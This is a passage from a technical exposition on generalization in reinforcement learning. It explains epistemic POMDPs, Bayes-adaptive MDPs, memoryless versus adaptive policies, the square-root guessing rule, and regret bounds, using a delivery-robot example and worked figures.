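2. Draw a starting state from M's own distribution of starting states, ρ_M.
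3. At each step, show the agent the ordinary state s and let M determine the reward and the next state.
4. Keep the same M until the episode ends.

Formally, the epistemic POMDP is a tuple (Sᵖᵒ, Oᵖᵒ, A, Tᵖᵒ, rᵖᵒ, ρᵖᵒ, γ). The actions A and the discount factor γ are those of the original problem. The other parts are:

- **States Sᵖᵒ:** pairs (M, s) of an environment and an ordinary state.
- **Observations Oᵖᵒ:** the ordinary state s alone.
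- **Starting distribution:** ρᵖᵒ(M, s₀) = P(M | D) × ρ_M(s₀).
- **Transitions:** Tᵖᵒ((M', s') | (M, s), a) = T_M(s' | s, a) if M' = M, and 0 otherwise.
- **Rewards:** rᵖᵒ((M, s), a) = r_M(s, a).

The condition M' = M in the transition rule keeps the environment from changing during an episode. What the agent sees early on is therefore evidence about what will happen later. Its belief about M changes after each step by the same rule as any other POMDP belief:

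b'(M) ∝ T_M(s' | s, a) × b(M)

If the agent also observes its rewards, the probability that M gives to the latest reward enters as a further factor.

In the delivery robot example, the training cards leave the picture rule and the border rule with a posterior probability of 0.5 each. This time, the staff never mix up the rooms. A clerk shows the robot a card with a microscope and a red border. The parcel belongs in the laboratory under the picture rule and in the kitchen under the border rule. The robot can reach either room in 20 steps and needs another 20 to get from one to the other.

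A robot that drives to the laboratory and keeps knocking until time runs out earns 0.80 under the picture rule and −1 under the border rule, so its expected return in the epistemic POMDP is −0.10. A robot that tries the laboratory and then drives on to the kitchen if nobody takes the parcel earns 0.80 under the picture rule and 0.60 under the border rule, so its expected return is 0.70. If the robot knew which rule was true, it could earn 0.80 under either rule without any memory.

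Each M in this construction is a whole contextual MDP, although "sampled environment" can sound like a single building or level. For the delivery robot, M covers every building and every card, including the correct room for each card. If M were only one context, the robot could identify it by looking, and nothing would be hidden. With three rooms and ten unfamiliar cards, 3¹⁰ = 59,049 complete assignments of rooms to cards agree on every training card, and the posterior spreads its probability over those that the prior allows.

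### Proposition 5.1

The construction is useful because of a result that Ghosh and colleagues state as Proposition 5.1. Suppose the true environment M is a draw from the prior P(M), and training supplies data D from it. Then, for every policy π,

return of π in the epistemic POMDP = E[ J_M(π) | D ]

The right-hand side is the expected test return of π given the evidence from training, so a policy is Bayes-optimal for the test exactly when it is optimal in the epistemic POMDP.

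The proof has two steps. First, take any policy π, with or without memory, and write h_t for what the agent has observed and done up to step t. In the epistemic POMDP, the probability of a trajectory s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, … is

Σ_M P(M | D) × ρ_M(s₀) × Πₜ π(aₜ | hₜ) T_M(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

For each M, the factors after P(M | D) give the probability of that trajectory when π acts in M alone. This works because π depends only on h_t, which does not include M. Rewards also come from M, so the expected return of an episode in which M was drawn is J_M(π). Averaging over the draw gives

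return of π in the epistemic POMDP = Σ_M P(M | D) J_M(π)

Second, in the real test, the true environment has the distribution P(M) before training, so by Bayes' rule its distribution given D is P(M | D). The expected test return given D is therefore the same sum, which completes the proof.

The equality holds for each policy conditional on D, so it also holds for a policy that training selected using D. It needs no correction such as a union bound, because the return in the epistemic POMDP is an average over environments that fit the data, including those in which the training contexts are misleading.

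The proposition makes a strong assumption that the prior is well specified, meaning that the true environment is drawn from the distribution the learner started with. Suppose the learner's prior had given the picture rule a probability of zero. The epistemic POMDP would then contain only the border rule, which sends the red-bordered microscope to the kitchen. A robot that knocks at the kitchen until time runs out and one that tries the kitchen and then the laboratory would both have a calculated return of 0.80, so the learner would have no reason to prefer either. If the picture rule is true, the first robot earns −1 and the second earns 0.60.

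The likelihood P(D | M) also has to account for how the training data were collected. If the developers left out every card they found hard to read, a learner that treats the training cards as a random sample will have the wrong posterior. The bounds in the previous section require the contexts to be independent draws, but the epistemic POMDP does not. Ghosh and colleagues note that their theory also applies to learning from recorded data, and to any other setting where the data leave the environment ambiguous.

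The remaining premises concern the test, which must take place in the same environment M that produced the training data, with contexts drawn from M's own distribution. The agent must receive no information about M other than D and what it observes during the episode, and it must carry nothing over from one test episode to the next.

Even when all of this holds, the proposition gives an average over the environments that the learner considers possible. The robot that knocks only at the laboratory has an expected return of −0.10 for the red-bordered microscope. But the real world has one rule, so if the makers test that card a hundred times, the robot will average either 0.80 or −1. The epistemic POMDP redraws the rule for every episode, which leaves the expected return unchanged but spreads out mistakes that would all occur together in the real world.

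### Seeing a context without knowing what it means

The agent can see the context, because the clerk holds the card up to the robot's camera. It is therefore not obvious what is partially observable.

The robot doesn't know what the card requires. In the epistemic POMDP, the card is part of the observation s, and the dictionary that links cards to rooms is part of M. The robot would therefore benefit from seeing the dictionary, but not from a better camera. Ghosh and colleagues make the same point with a game in which an agent sees an image and has to guess its label. Each M is a different labeling function that fits the training images. If all of these functions agree on a new image, the agent can give that label. Partial observability arises only for images on which they disagree, so it can vary between contexts within the same task. For example, a robot may be certain about a new drawing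 of a saucepan but unsure about an anchor.

More training doesn't supply information that is missing from the state. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) describes tasks in which the state does not reveal the parameters behind the dynamics, as with the simulated robots that could not sense gravity. Training longer would teach such a robot how to move under each strength of gravity, but it would still have to find out which strength it faced. If the delivery robot's only problem is that it doesn't know what the cards mean, enough training removes that problem.

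Rahme (2022), one of Ghosh's co-authors, tested in the dissertation *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* whether a method designed for hidden contexts also helps with unfamiliar ones. Rahme trained a recurrent network, which has a memory of the episode so far, to predict which training level the agent was in. The policy received the network's internal summary along with the ordinary observation. On four Procgen games, the network identified the training level more than 99% of the time. But after 25 million steps, the agent's return on new levels was no better than that of PPO (proximal policy optimization), the standard algorithm Rahme's method was built on. The agent scored 5.25 against PPO's 5.11 in Maze and 2.83 against 2.84 in Heist, and was slightly behind in Dodgeball and further behind in BigFish. The scores varied considerably between runs, so they do not show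 that the addition did harm.

Rahme's explanation is that the levels were already fully observed in training, so the agent had no need to infer them and gained nothing by learning to react when its first interpretation proved wrong. Memory makes adaptation possible, but an agent learns to adapt only if it faces the same kind of uncertainty in training as in the test.

### Latent MDPs and meta-reinforcement learning

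In several other models, the agent also cannot identify its environment at the start. These models differ in where the uncertainty comes from and what would remove it.

| Model | What the agent does not know | Source of the uncertainty | Effect of more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic POMDP | How the one true environment behaves in new contexts | Too few training contexts | The uncertainty shrinks and can disappear |
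| Latent MDP | Which of several environments it is in | The world makes a new hidden draw each episode | The agent learns the environments but still has to identify the current one |
| Meta-reinforcement learning | Which task it has | The world contains a distribution of tasks | The agent gets better at identifying new tasks |
| Bayes-adaptive MDP | How its one environment behaves | Too little experience so far | No separate training phase is needed; the uncertainty shrinks as the agent acts |

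In a latent MDP, each episode takes place in one of several MDPs, and the agent is not told which. The website that does not know its visitors' age or gender is an example. The epistemic POMDP is mathematically a latent MDP too, with the posterior in place of the frequencies of the different environments. But a posterior probability reflects the learner's uncertainty, so if a learner gives the border rule a probability of 30%, enough data should move that number to 0 or 1, whereas if 30% of a website's visitors are over 60, more data would only make the estimate of that share more accurate.

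*ECHO* (2026) makes a similar distinction for language-model agents that gather information before they answer. Such an agent may know exactly how the environment works but still lack a fact about the current task. *ECHO* treats this as a special case of the same mathematics, since in both cases the agent acts on a belief and updates it.

Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent on many tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) explain that the tasks in meta-reinforcement learning actually differ, whereas the epistemic POMDP assumes a single true environment and the variety exists only in the learner's beliefs about it. They conclude that meta-reinforcement learning methods do not solve the epistemic POMDP without modification.

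In the delivery robot example, a meta-learner could practice in many companies, each with its own dictionary of cards, and would learn that trying a second door is useful. But the robot trains with only one dictionary, so it can learn what each training card means, and after that a second attempt is never useful. It could practice with the other dictionaries in the posterior only if someone built or simulated companies that use them.

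### From Bayes-adaptive MDPs to a single test episode

Treating an unknown MDP as a POMDP is much older than the work on generalization. In the dissertation *Optimal learning*, Duff (2002) studied how to compute good policies for what are now known as Bayes-adaptive MDPs. The state in such a model is a pair (s, b) of the ordinary state and the current posterior over environments. Each action changes both, so the agent can weigh the reward it expects now against the later value of what it would learn. The agent needs no separate exploration rule, because the expected return already includes the value of information.

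Duff and Barto's *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems* had already described the exact solution as computationally intractable in general. With two actions and two possible outcomes per step, a planner that follows every branch for 20 steps has to consider 4²⁰, or about a trillion, sequences. Duff and Barto proposed approximating parts of the MDP by bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. For an important class of bandit problems, the optimal strategy can be computed relatively efficiently.

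Ni and colleagues treat the epistemic POMDP and Duff's Bayes-adaptive MDP as the same problem, and Ghosh and colleagues also say that their model rests on well-understood ideas. Earlier work in Bayesian reinforcement learning mostly studied how an agent should explore a single environment in which it keeps learning. Ghosh and colleagues instead separate training from testing, so the agent first receives a fixed set of training contexts and is then scored by its return in a single test episode. They also showed that the same uncertainty arises when every context is visible and the underlying task is an ordinary MDP.

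A method that does well over many episodes can do poorly when only one is scored. Thompson sampling, a popular exploration method, draws one environment from the posterior, acts for a while as if it were the true one, then updates the posterior and draws again. Given the red-bordered microscope, a robot that draws once per episode would pick one of the two rules at random and knock only at that rule's door. It would pick the wrong rule half the time, for an expected return of −0.10. Over a hundred episodes this would hardly matter, since the first would reveal the true rule, but in a one-episode test the robot has no chance to use what it learned.

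*Beyond Markovian* (2025) applies the older model, the Bayes-adaptive MDP, to language models to explain why one that solves problems step by step should ever revise its reasoning. In an ordinary MDP with discounting or a limited length, a policy that makes and then corrects a mistake can do no better than one that answers correctly right away, because the correction takes extra text. In a Bayes-adaptive MDP, trying an approach and then reconsidering it can be worthwhile because the result reduces uncertainty about which MDP the model is in. The zookeeper's windows similarly look inferior in training, where the robot can learn everything it needs to know about the maps.

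### What a posterior means for a neural network

Training produces one set of weights, and most trained networks do not store a posterior. The robot's policy behaves in some definite way for each card, whether or not the training data determined what the card meant.

Proposition 5.1 still applies, because it holds for any policy and does not require the agent to have beliefs. The posterior can belong to whoever evaluates the robot. But the expected return then depends on the evaluator's prior, and the training data cannot determine which prior is right. For the robot that knocks only at the laboratory, an evaluator who gives both rules a probability of 0.5 calculates an expected return of −0.10 on the red-bordered microscope, while one who gives the picture rule a probability of 0.95 calculates 0.71.

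Training a policy for the epistemic POMDP requires environments to draw from. Ghosh and colleagues regard an exact posterior as impractical for agents that act on images, because it would require coherent models of whole environments and a way to track their probabilities. They instead use the bootstrap, a statistical method that approximates uncertainty by resampling the data. With 200 training levels, each bootstrap sample consists of 200 levels drawn with replacement. Some levels repeat and others are left out, so a sample contains about 127 different levels on average. Each sample serves as one sampled environment. Their bootstrap-based algorithm, LEEP, normally uses four such samples.

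They call this a crude approximation, and it differs from a real posterior in more than the number of samples. Dictionaries drawn from the posterior agree on the training cards but may disagree on new ones, whereas bootstrap sets contain no new cards and agree on any training card they share. Disagreement arises only indirectly, when policies trained on different sets respond differently to a card that some of them have not seen. This imitates the test, because a card missing from a policy's set is new to that policy. But if every training card fits both the picture rule and the border rule, so does every card in every bootstrap set.

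Ni and colleagues approximate the posterior with an ensemble of networks, each trained on the same recorded data to predict rewards and next states. Each network counts as one candidate environment and gets equal probability. In their example, there are two options to choose from, and the data cover only one. The networks' predictions nearly agreed for the option in the data and differed about ten times as much for the other. A posterior should likewise be more uncertain about the option missing from the data. However, the amount of disagreement about that option depends on how the networks were built and trained, not on a deliberate judgment about which rewards are plausible.

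They then train a recurrent policy on environments drawn from the ensemble. The policy learns to respond to the history of the episode without calculating a probability for any environment, and Ni and colleagues describe its memory as an implicit belief about the true environment. The policy practices only in environments that the ensemble contains. If every network in the delivery robot's ensemble had learned the border rule, the policy would never practice in an environment where the picture decides the room.

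## How should an agent act when it is unsure what a new context requires?

By Proposition 5.1, the best policy for new contexts is the best policy in the epistemic POMDP. One can compute that policy exactly in small problems, and Ghosh and colleagues begin with the picture-labeling game mentioned earlier. The right label earns a reward of 0 and ends the episode. A wrong label earns −1, and the agent must label the same picture again. Without discounting, the agent's return is minus the number of wrong guesses.

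An agent that mislabels a new picture gets another try, so its return depends on what it does after a wrong guess as well as on its first guess. If the episode always ended after one guess, this would be ordinary classification.

### The FashionMNIST experiment

Ghosh and colleagues tried this with FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures with ten possible labels. They trained an agent on 10,000 pictures, tested it on a separate set and stopped every episode after 20 guesses. The agent was a DQN (deep Q-network), which learns to estimate the return of each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. Before training, they filled its store of experience with every label tried on every training picture, so poor exploration cannot explain the result.

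The experiment compared the DQN with two variants. One variant makes the DQN's first guess and, if that is wrong, guesses at random among the ten labels from then on. The other uses a classifier with the same network design and tries the labels in order, from most to least probable. All three did equally well in training, but the DQN did worst on new pictures. It always gives the same picture the same label, so it is either right immediately or wrong 20 times.

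Suppose all three agents' first guesses are wrong for one new picture in ten. A test that scored only the first guess would rate them the same. But the DQN averages −2, and the variant that switches to random guessing averages about −0.88. The variant that eliminates labels averages between −0.1 and −0.9, because it can be wrong at most nine times per picture.

The DQN has to repeat a wrong guess because it sees only the picture, which looks the same afterward. Ghosh and colleagues argue that this problem extends to any method that treats the training set as an MDP, because such a method aims for a policy that is optimal in an MDP, and that policy needs neither memory nor randomness. They describe the same failure in mazes that the agent sees from above. An agent that misjudges an unfamiliar maze and walks into a wall stays in the same place, so it sees the same thing and walks into the wall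 again.

Language models have a record of what they have just tried, but this alone helps little. *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports on a small model trained to answer math questions in one attempt. Telling the model that its answer was wrong and letting it try again raised its accuracy only from 42.3% to 43.2%. Training on multiple attempts helps more. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes training in which a wrong answer is followed only by a message such as "Let's try again". This improved accuracy over several attempts by up to 14%.

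*Beyond Markovian* includes a simple version of the problem. A small network writes a sequence of 0s, 1s and 2s and earns a reward if it repeats the symbol in its prompt three times in a row within 29 steps, which is just long enough to include all 27 possible triplets. The prompt is 0 or 1 in training and 2 in the test. A network given standard training memorized 000 and 111 and failed the test. A second network earned credit in training for trying any candidate triplet it had not yet ruled out, and it did well in the test. It learned faster when the only candidates were 000, 111 and 222, so the method benefits from a good list of candidates.

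### Process of elimination

Let p(y) be the agent's probability that y is the right label for a new picture, which is the total posterior probability of the environments where y is right. Suppose p(y) is 0.7 for coat, 0.2 for t-shirt and 0.1 for bag.

An agent with memory should never repeat a guess, because a correct guess would have ended the episode. It only has to choose the order in which to try the labels. If a less probable label comes just before a more probable one, swapping them lowers the expected number of wrong guesses by the difference between their probabilities. Starting with the t-shirt instead of the coat, for example, adds 0.5 expected wrong guesses. The best order is therefore from most to least probable, and Ghosh and colleagues prove that this also holds with discounting. For this picture, the expected number of wrong guesses in that order is 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.4.

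| Strategy | Probability that the first guess is right | Expected wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination, most probable label first | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Best memoryless policy | 0.44 | 1.56 |
| Guess each label with its own probability | 0.54 | 2.00 |
| Guess uniformly at random | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| Repeat the most probable label for 20 steps | 0.70 | 6.00 |

The last row depends on the 20-step limit. Without it, an agent that repeats a wrong label would go on forever, while the other figures would hardly change.

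Elimination works only because the agent finds out whether it was right. It doesn't need to see its reward, because being asked again means its last guess was wrong. If every episode instead had exactly 20 guesses and the agent got no sign of which were right, it would face the same odds on every guess. The best guess would then always be "coat". The agent would again expect 6 wrong guesses, but now no other strategy could do better.

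### The square-root rule

The second row of the table belongs to an agent that cannot remember its guesses but can choose at random. Let π(y) be the probability that it guesses y, which is the same at every step. If y is the right label, the agent needs 1/π(y) guesses on average, and all but the last are wrong. Averaging over the possible labels gives

expected wrong guesses = Σ p(y)/π(y) − 1

The agent has to choose the values of π(y), which must add up to 1. Moving a small amount of probability δ to label y reduces the sum by about δ × p(y)/π(y)². At the minimum this ratio must be the same for every label, because otherwise the agent could gain by moving probability from one label to another. So π(y)² is proportional to p(y), and

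π(y) = √p(y) / Σ √p(y')

where the sum runs over all labels y'. The sum p(y)/π(y) is a convex function of π, so this solution is the minimum. Putting it back into the formula gives (Σ √p(y))² − 1 wrong guesses. For the picture above, the agent should guess coat 52% of the time, t-shirt 28% and bag 20%, and it will make 1.56 wrong guesses on average.

An agent that guesses each label as often as it believes that label to be right does no better on average than one that guesses uniformly. Every ratio p(y)/π(y) is then 1, so the expected number of wrong guesses is the number of labels minus 1. The agent tries unlikely labels too rarely. If the picture shows a bag, the agent needs ten guesses on average to find out. The square root makes it try unlikely labels more often.

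This holds only if future rewards matter. With a discount factor of 0, only the first guess counts, and the best policy chooses the most probable label, as in supervised learning. For the coat, t-shirt and bag, always guessing "coat" remains the best memoryless policy until the discount factor exceeds about 0.47. Above that, the agent should sometimes guess "t-shirt" too, and the full square-root rule applies when there is no discounting.

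The rule appears in several fields. Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, derived it for an agent that repeats a task until it succeeds. Their example is a physician who is unsure of a patient's illness and prescribes one treatment after another, trying to minimize the number of visits. The rule is best only if the physician keeps no record of which treatments have failed. If three treatments have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 of being the right one, a physician without records needs 2.56 visits on average, while one with records needs 1.4.

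In information theory, the same formula applies to a person trying to identify a hidden object by making independent guesses. *Are Guessing, Source Coding, and Tasks Partitioning Birds of a Feather?* (2020) credits this result to Sundaresan. The expected number of guesses, (Σ √p(y))², is the exponential of the Rényi entropy of order 1/2, which measures how spread out the probabilities are.

This connection also gives a limit on how much memory can help. *A Unified Framework for Problems on Guessing, Source Coding and Task Partitioning* (2019) presents Arikan's theorem that a guesser with memory needs at least (Σ √p(y))² / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M) guesses on average when there are M possible labels. For the three labels above, this minimum is just under 1.4, so elimination almost reaches it. For ten labels the divisor is 2.93, so memory can reduce the total number of guesses to about a third at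 best. In the worked example, most of the wrong guesses come from repeating one label. Choosing at random reduces the expected number of wrong guesses from 6 to 1.56, and memory reduces it further to 0.4.

Memory also helps when the agent's probabilities are inaccurate, because elimination depends only on their order. Suppose an overconfident agent gives the coat 0.98, the t-shirt 0.015 and the bag 0.005, when 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 would be accurate. By elimination, it still makes 0.4 wrong guesses on average. If it instead applies the square-root rule to its own probabilities, it makes 3.44, which is worse than guessing uniformly.

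Whether an agent is memoryless depends on what counts as an observation. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) notes that adding the memory to the state turns a policy with finite memory into a memoryless one. If the screen listed the rejected labels next to the picture, even a memoryless agent could choose a label by elimination.

### Being right in 99% of environments

The guessing task suggests that an agent should do what is most likely to be right and change course if it fails. In Proposition B.1, Ghosh and colleagues prove that doing what is most likely to be right can be worse than acting at random if the agent cannot change course.

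Their construction has two candidate environments, each with two states and two actions. "Stay" always earns 0. "Switch" earns 1 in environment A and −c in environment B. The posterior gives B a small probability ε, so a policy that always switches is optimal with probability 1 − ε. Its expected reward per step is

(1 − ε) × 1 − ε × c = 1 − (c + 1)ε

A policy that acts at random, picking each action half the time, earns half as much as always switching, so it does better when always switching earns a negative amount. With ε = 0.01 and c = 199, always switching earns −1 per step and acting at random earns −0.5.

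The result depends on a harsh penalty. At ε = 0.01, always switching is worse than acting at random only if c is above 99. If the penalty were no larger than the ordinary reward, the result would hold only if B had a probability above one half. The result also depends on the agent being unable to adapt. With a discount factor of 0.9, always switching has an expected return of −10, acting at random −5 and always staying 0. An agent that sees and remembers its rewards can switch once, then keep switching if it earned 1 or stay if it lost 199. Its expected return is 7.91, even though its expected reward on the first step is −1.

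### Actions that are best in no candidate environment

One might hope to find the best policy for each candidate environment and then combine them. Proposition B.2 rules this out as a general method for memoryless agents. There are again two candidates, now equally probable, and three actions:

| Action | Reward in A | Reward in B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch 1 | 1 | −2 | −0.5 |
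| Switch 2 | −2 | 1 | −0.5 |

An agent that knew its environment would always take switch 1 in A and switch 2 in B. The best memoryless policy always stays, although staying is optimal in neither environment and no mixture of the two optimal policies would include it.

The size of the penalty matters here too, because either switch would be better than staying if the penalty for the wrong one were less than 1. In this construction, an agent that remembers its rewards would usually not stay. It could try switch 1 once, with an expected loss of 0.5, and then earn 1 per step in whichever environment it was in. This is better than staying if the discount factor is above 1/3. Ghosh and colleagues state the formal result only for memoryless policies, but their informal summary omits this restriction.

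The broader claim can also hold for an agent with memory, if the agent can spend steps to get information. For the delivery robot with the red-bordered microscope, trying the laboratory and then the kitchen gave an expected return of 0.70. Suppose the robot can also spend five steps calling the clerk to ask which room is right. It then delivers on step 25 and earns 0.75 under both the picture rule and the border rule. A robot that knew the rule would never call, because calling would lower its return by 0.05. Calling is therefore optimal for a robot that does not know which candidate environment it is in, even though it is suboptimal in both.

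### Rewarding randomness

If a memoryless agent should act partly at random, a simple remedy is to reward randomness during training. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning does this by adding the entropy of the policy, −Σ π(a) ln π(a), to the reward. In a problem with a single decision, where action k earns r_k, the policy that maximizes the total is

π(k) = exp(r_k) / Σ exp(r_j)

Proposition B.3, which builds on the work of Eysenbach and Levine, connects maximum-entropy training to the guessing task. The square-root rule requires π(k) to be proportional to √p(k), and the maximum-entropy policy satisfies this rule if p(k) is proportional to exp(2r_k). So for any set of rewards, there is one posterior for which maximum-entropy training produces the best memoryless policy.

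But there is no reason to expect the agent to have that posterior. If an agent gets one guess among three labels, with a reward of 0 for the right label and −1 for a wrong one, maximum-entropy training gives the right label a probability of 0.58 and each of the others 0.21. By the square-root rule, those probabilities are optimal for an agent that is 79% sure of one label and gives each of the others about 11%. The objective requires the same randomness for every training picture, because the rewards are the same whether a picture is easy or hard to recognize.

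To get the right policy for a different posterior, a designer could set each reward to half the logarithm of the label's probability, but this requires already knowing the posterior. Eysenbach and Levine prove a more general version for tasks with many steps, which holds if some policy can produce each trajectory with a probability proportional to the square root of the probability that it is the right one. They acknowledge that their proof does not specify how to obtain the reward function. They suggest that maximum-entropy methods may work well in practice because they solve some problem of this kind, even if nobody knows which one.

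### Random only where uncertain

In Proposition B.4, Ghosh and colleagues describe a task in which an agent does badly if it acts with no randomness or with the same amount of randomness everywhere. The agent descends a binary tree, turning left or right at each level. There are two equally probable environments, one with the goal at the far left of the bottom row and the other with it at the far right. Reaching the goal earns 1 and ends the episode. Reaching any other position in the bottom row earns nothing and returns the agent to the top.

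The best memoryless policy flips a coin at the top and then keeps turning the same way. It needs no memory to do this, because its position in the tree shows which way it turned first. Each descent has a one-half chance of reaching the goal.

An agent that always turns left never finds the goal on the right. An agent with some randomness at every turn will probably make a wrong turn somewhere on the way down, and a single wrong turn wastes the descent. If a descent takes n steps and reaches the goal with probability q, the expected return is

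V = γⁿq / (1 − γⁿ(1 − q))

For a tree that takes 20 turns to descend and a discount factor of 0.99, this gives:

| Policy | Expected return |
|---|---|
| Knows where the goal is | 0.818 |
| Remembers: tries the far left, then the far right | 0.743 |
| Flips a coin at the top, then keeps turning the same way | 0.692 |
| Always turns left | 0.409 |
| Flips a coin at the top, then turns the other way 10% of the time | 0.233 |
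| Turns at random everywhere | 0.000004 |

The agent with 10% randomness needs about 15 descents on average, compared with two for the agent that is random only at the top. With any fixed amount of randomness below the top, the agent's advantage over purely random turning shrinks toward zero as a fraction of the best memoryless policy's advantage as the tree gets deeper. This happens even though the worst penalty is another trip from the top. The comparison assumes that the agent is memoryless. An agent that remembers where it has been can do better than any of the random policies without acting randomly.

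*Beyond Markovian* uses a similar tree to argue that adaptive policies can do exponentially better than memoryless ones. In its example, four answers at different points of the tree are equally likely, and a memoryless policy has an expected return of at most 1/4, while an adaptive policy has a return of 1. This limit applies to a memoryless policy that commits to one path. If the agent can backtrack, has plenty of time and the penalty for delay is small, a memoryless policy that turns at random will also eventually find the answer.

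Randomness can partly replace memory. *Human-in-the-Loop Synthesis for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2018) gives an example in which a deterministic memoryless policy reaches the target with probability 2/3. A randomized memoryless policy can do better but always has some chance of failing, while a policy with memory succeeds every time.

Other work on POMDPs supports the idea that an agent should act randomly only where it is uncertain. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) proves that every POMDP has an optimal memoryless policy of limited randomness. *Geometry of Policy Improvement* (2017) adds that the more an agent's observation reveals about the state, the less random its policy needs to be. Ghosh and colleagues apply this to mazes, where a memoryless agent might follow a fixed route in mazes like those it trained in and explore at random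 in unfamiliar ones. A general bonus for randomness rewards random actions in both kinds of maze.

### When the uncertainty makes no difference

An agent can ignore its uncertainty if one policy is optimal in every candidate environment. Ordinary training methods for MDPs are then enough, even if the candidates differ in other ways. For example, the delivery robot may not know how slippery a new floor is, but it doesn't need to find out if it should take the same route at the same speed either way.

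This follows from the definition of the epistemic POMDP, in which a policy's return is its average return over the candidates. Write J*_M for the highest return that any policy can achieve in environment M. Even the Bayes-optimal policy cannot earn more than the average of these values, so

loss of π compared with the Bayes-optimal policy ≤ Σ P(M | D) × (J*_M − J_M(π))

If π is optimal in every candidate environment, the right-hand side is zero. If π is within 0.05 of optimal in every candidate, it loses at most 0.05, so the condition can safely be relaxed to near-optimality in every candidate. A policy that is optimal in almost all candidates can still do badly if its shortfall in the rest can be arbitrarily large, and the construction in Proposition B.1 uses this fact.

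The inequality also shows how much that proposition depends on the scale of the rewards. If returns lie between 0 and 1, as in the generalization bounds, a policy that is optimal with probability 0.99 loses at most 0.01. In the example with a penalty of 199, rescaling the rewards to between 0 and 1 reduces the advantage of acting at random from 0.5 to 0.0025 per step. Rescaling does not change how often accidents happen, or how much they matter to a designer who considers an accident 199 times as bad as a success is good.

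Irpan and Song proposed a similar condition for benchmarks, the principle of unchanged optimality, which says that one policy should be optimal in all training and test contexts. Their condition concerns the contexts of one true environment, whereas an agent can ignore its uncertainty only if one policy is optimal in every environment it considers possible. The delivery robot's task satisfies the principle, but if two candidate dictionaries assign the red-bordered microscope to different rooms, no policy is optimal under both.

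## What do the lower bounds rule out, and what does adaptation cost?

Contexts can require opposite actions, and Ye and colleagues turn this kind of conflict into a lower bound for agents that cannot tell which context they are in. Their Proposition 3.2 uses m contexts, each with a single decision. In context i, action i earns 1 and every other action earns 0, and all the contexts look the same. If context i has probability pᵢ and the agent chooses action i with probability qᵢ, then

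expected return = Σᵢ pᵢqᵢ ≤ max pᵢ

An agent that knew which context it was in would always earn 1, so every policy without that knowledge loses at least 1 − max pᵢ. With two equally likely contexts the loss is at least 0.5, and with ten it is at least 0.9. More training can't reduce the loss below this bound, which holds even for an agent that knows every possible context and its probability but not which one it is in.

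### Optimal in expectation and optimal per context

The example shows how far apart optimality in expectation and optimality per context can be. In symbols, the two standards are:

Best single policy: max over π of E[J(π, c)]

Best policy for each context: E[max over π of J(π, c)]

Choosing the best policy separately for each context gives an expected return at least as high as using the best single policy for all of them. With ten equally likely hidden contexts, the expected return can be 1 with separate policies and 0.1 with a single policy. A single policy can therefore be optimal in expectation and still fall 0.9 short of the per-context optimum.

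One policy can meet both standards if the agent can see the context and the policy class allows every combination of choices across contexts. Proposition 3.2 therefore doesn't apply to a robot that sees its card.

The difficulty is then the size of the class. For 1,000 cards and three rooms, there are 3¹⁰⁰⁰ possible dictionaries. For returns between 0 and 1, the union bound limits the gap to 0.1 after about 55,000 training contexts. By then the robot has seen practically every card many times. If its designers restrict it to a million dictionaries, about 900 contexts are enough. But the guarantee is then relative to the best of those million, which may give the wrong room for some cards.

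### Practice in the new context

No policy can do well in every hidden context from the start, so Ye and colleagues also let the agent practice in the new context for K episodes. They measure its regret, which is how much less total return it earns over those episodes than the best policy for that context would, averaged over contexts.

The policy collection-elimination algorithm prepares a shortlist of policies during training. It samples contexts, finds a nearly optimal policy for each one and tests every policy in every sampled context. It then keeps a small set of policies, each with a predicted return. For nearly every sampled context, some policy on the list is close to optimal and earns about its predicted return. If the list is too long for the sample to be reliable, the algorithm doubles the sample and repeats these steps.

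In the new context, the agent starts with the policy that has the highest predicted return. If the policy's average return differs from the prediction by more than chance would explain, the agent drops it and tries the next. This works because the list almost always contains a policy whose predicted return is about the best possible in the new context. The agent may try policies with higher predictions first, but it drops any that don't earn what the list predicts, and any that do are at least as good as that policy.

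Theorem 4.4 bounds the regret by about √(C·K), ignoring logarithmic factors and an added term of order C, where C is the smallest number of contexts with a combined probability of at least 1 − 1/√K. For K = 10,000 episodes, those contexts have to cover 99% of cases. If 100 contexts are enough, √(C·K) is 1,000, or 0.1 per episode. A standard algorithm without prior training has a regret bound of about √(|S||A|HK), where H is the number of steps in an episode. With 1,000 states, 4 actions and 100 steps, this is about 63,000, which is more than the maximum of 10,000 that an agent could lose by earning nothing. The prior training, however, takes on the order of C·K samples, or a million in this example.

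Theorem 4.5 shows that the algorithm is close to optimal in the worst case. For any method of training and practice, some distribution of contexts forces a regret of order √(C·K), or of order K if that is smaller. For example, if each of m equally likely one-step contexts like those above rewards a different action, the agent has to try the actions one by one, however long it trained.

The advantage of prior training also fades as practice continues. Theorem 4.1 compares an agent that knows the distribution of contexts exactly with one that knows nothing about it. The contexts are one-step problems in which the average rewards of the actions can take any values between 0 and 1. As the number of episodes K grows, the informed agent's regret is eventually at least 1/16 of the uninformed agent's, even if the distribution is sharply concentrated. The informed agent has a clear advantage on the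 first episode, because the other can only guess. But reducing regret over many episodes requires ever finer comparisons between actions, which come from practice rather than from fixed prior knowledge. Ye and colleagues conjecture that the ratio of the two regrets could be close to 1. The theorem doesn't extend to every family of contexts, because if only one context were possible, an agent that knew it would have no regret.

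*Test-Time Regret Minimization in Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti and Tamar, 2024) studies an agent that knows the rewards and dynamics of each of m possible contexts and only has to find out which one it is in. Even so, its worst-case regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes, the same rate as without any training.

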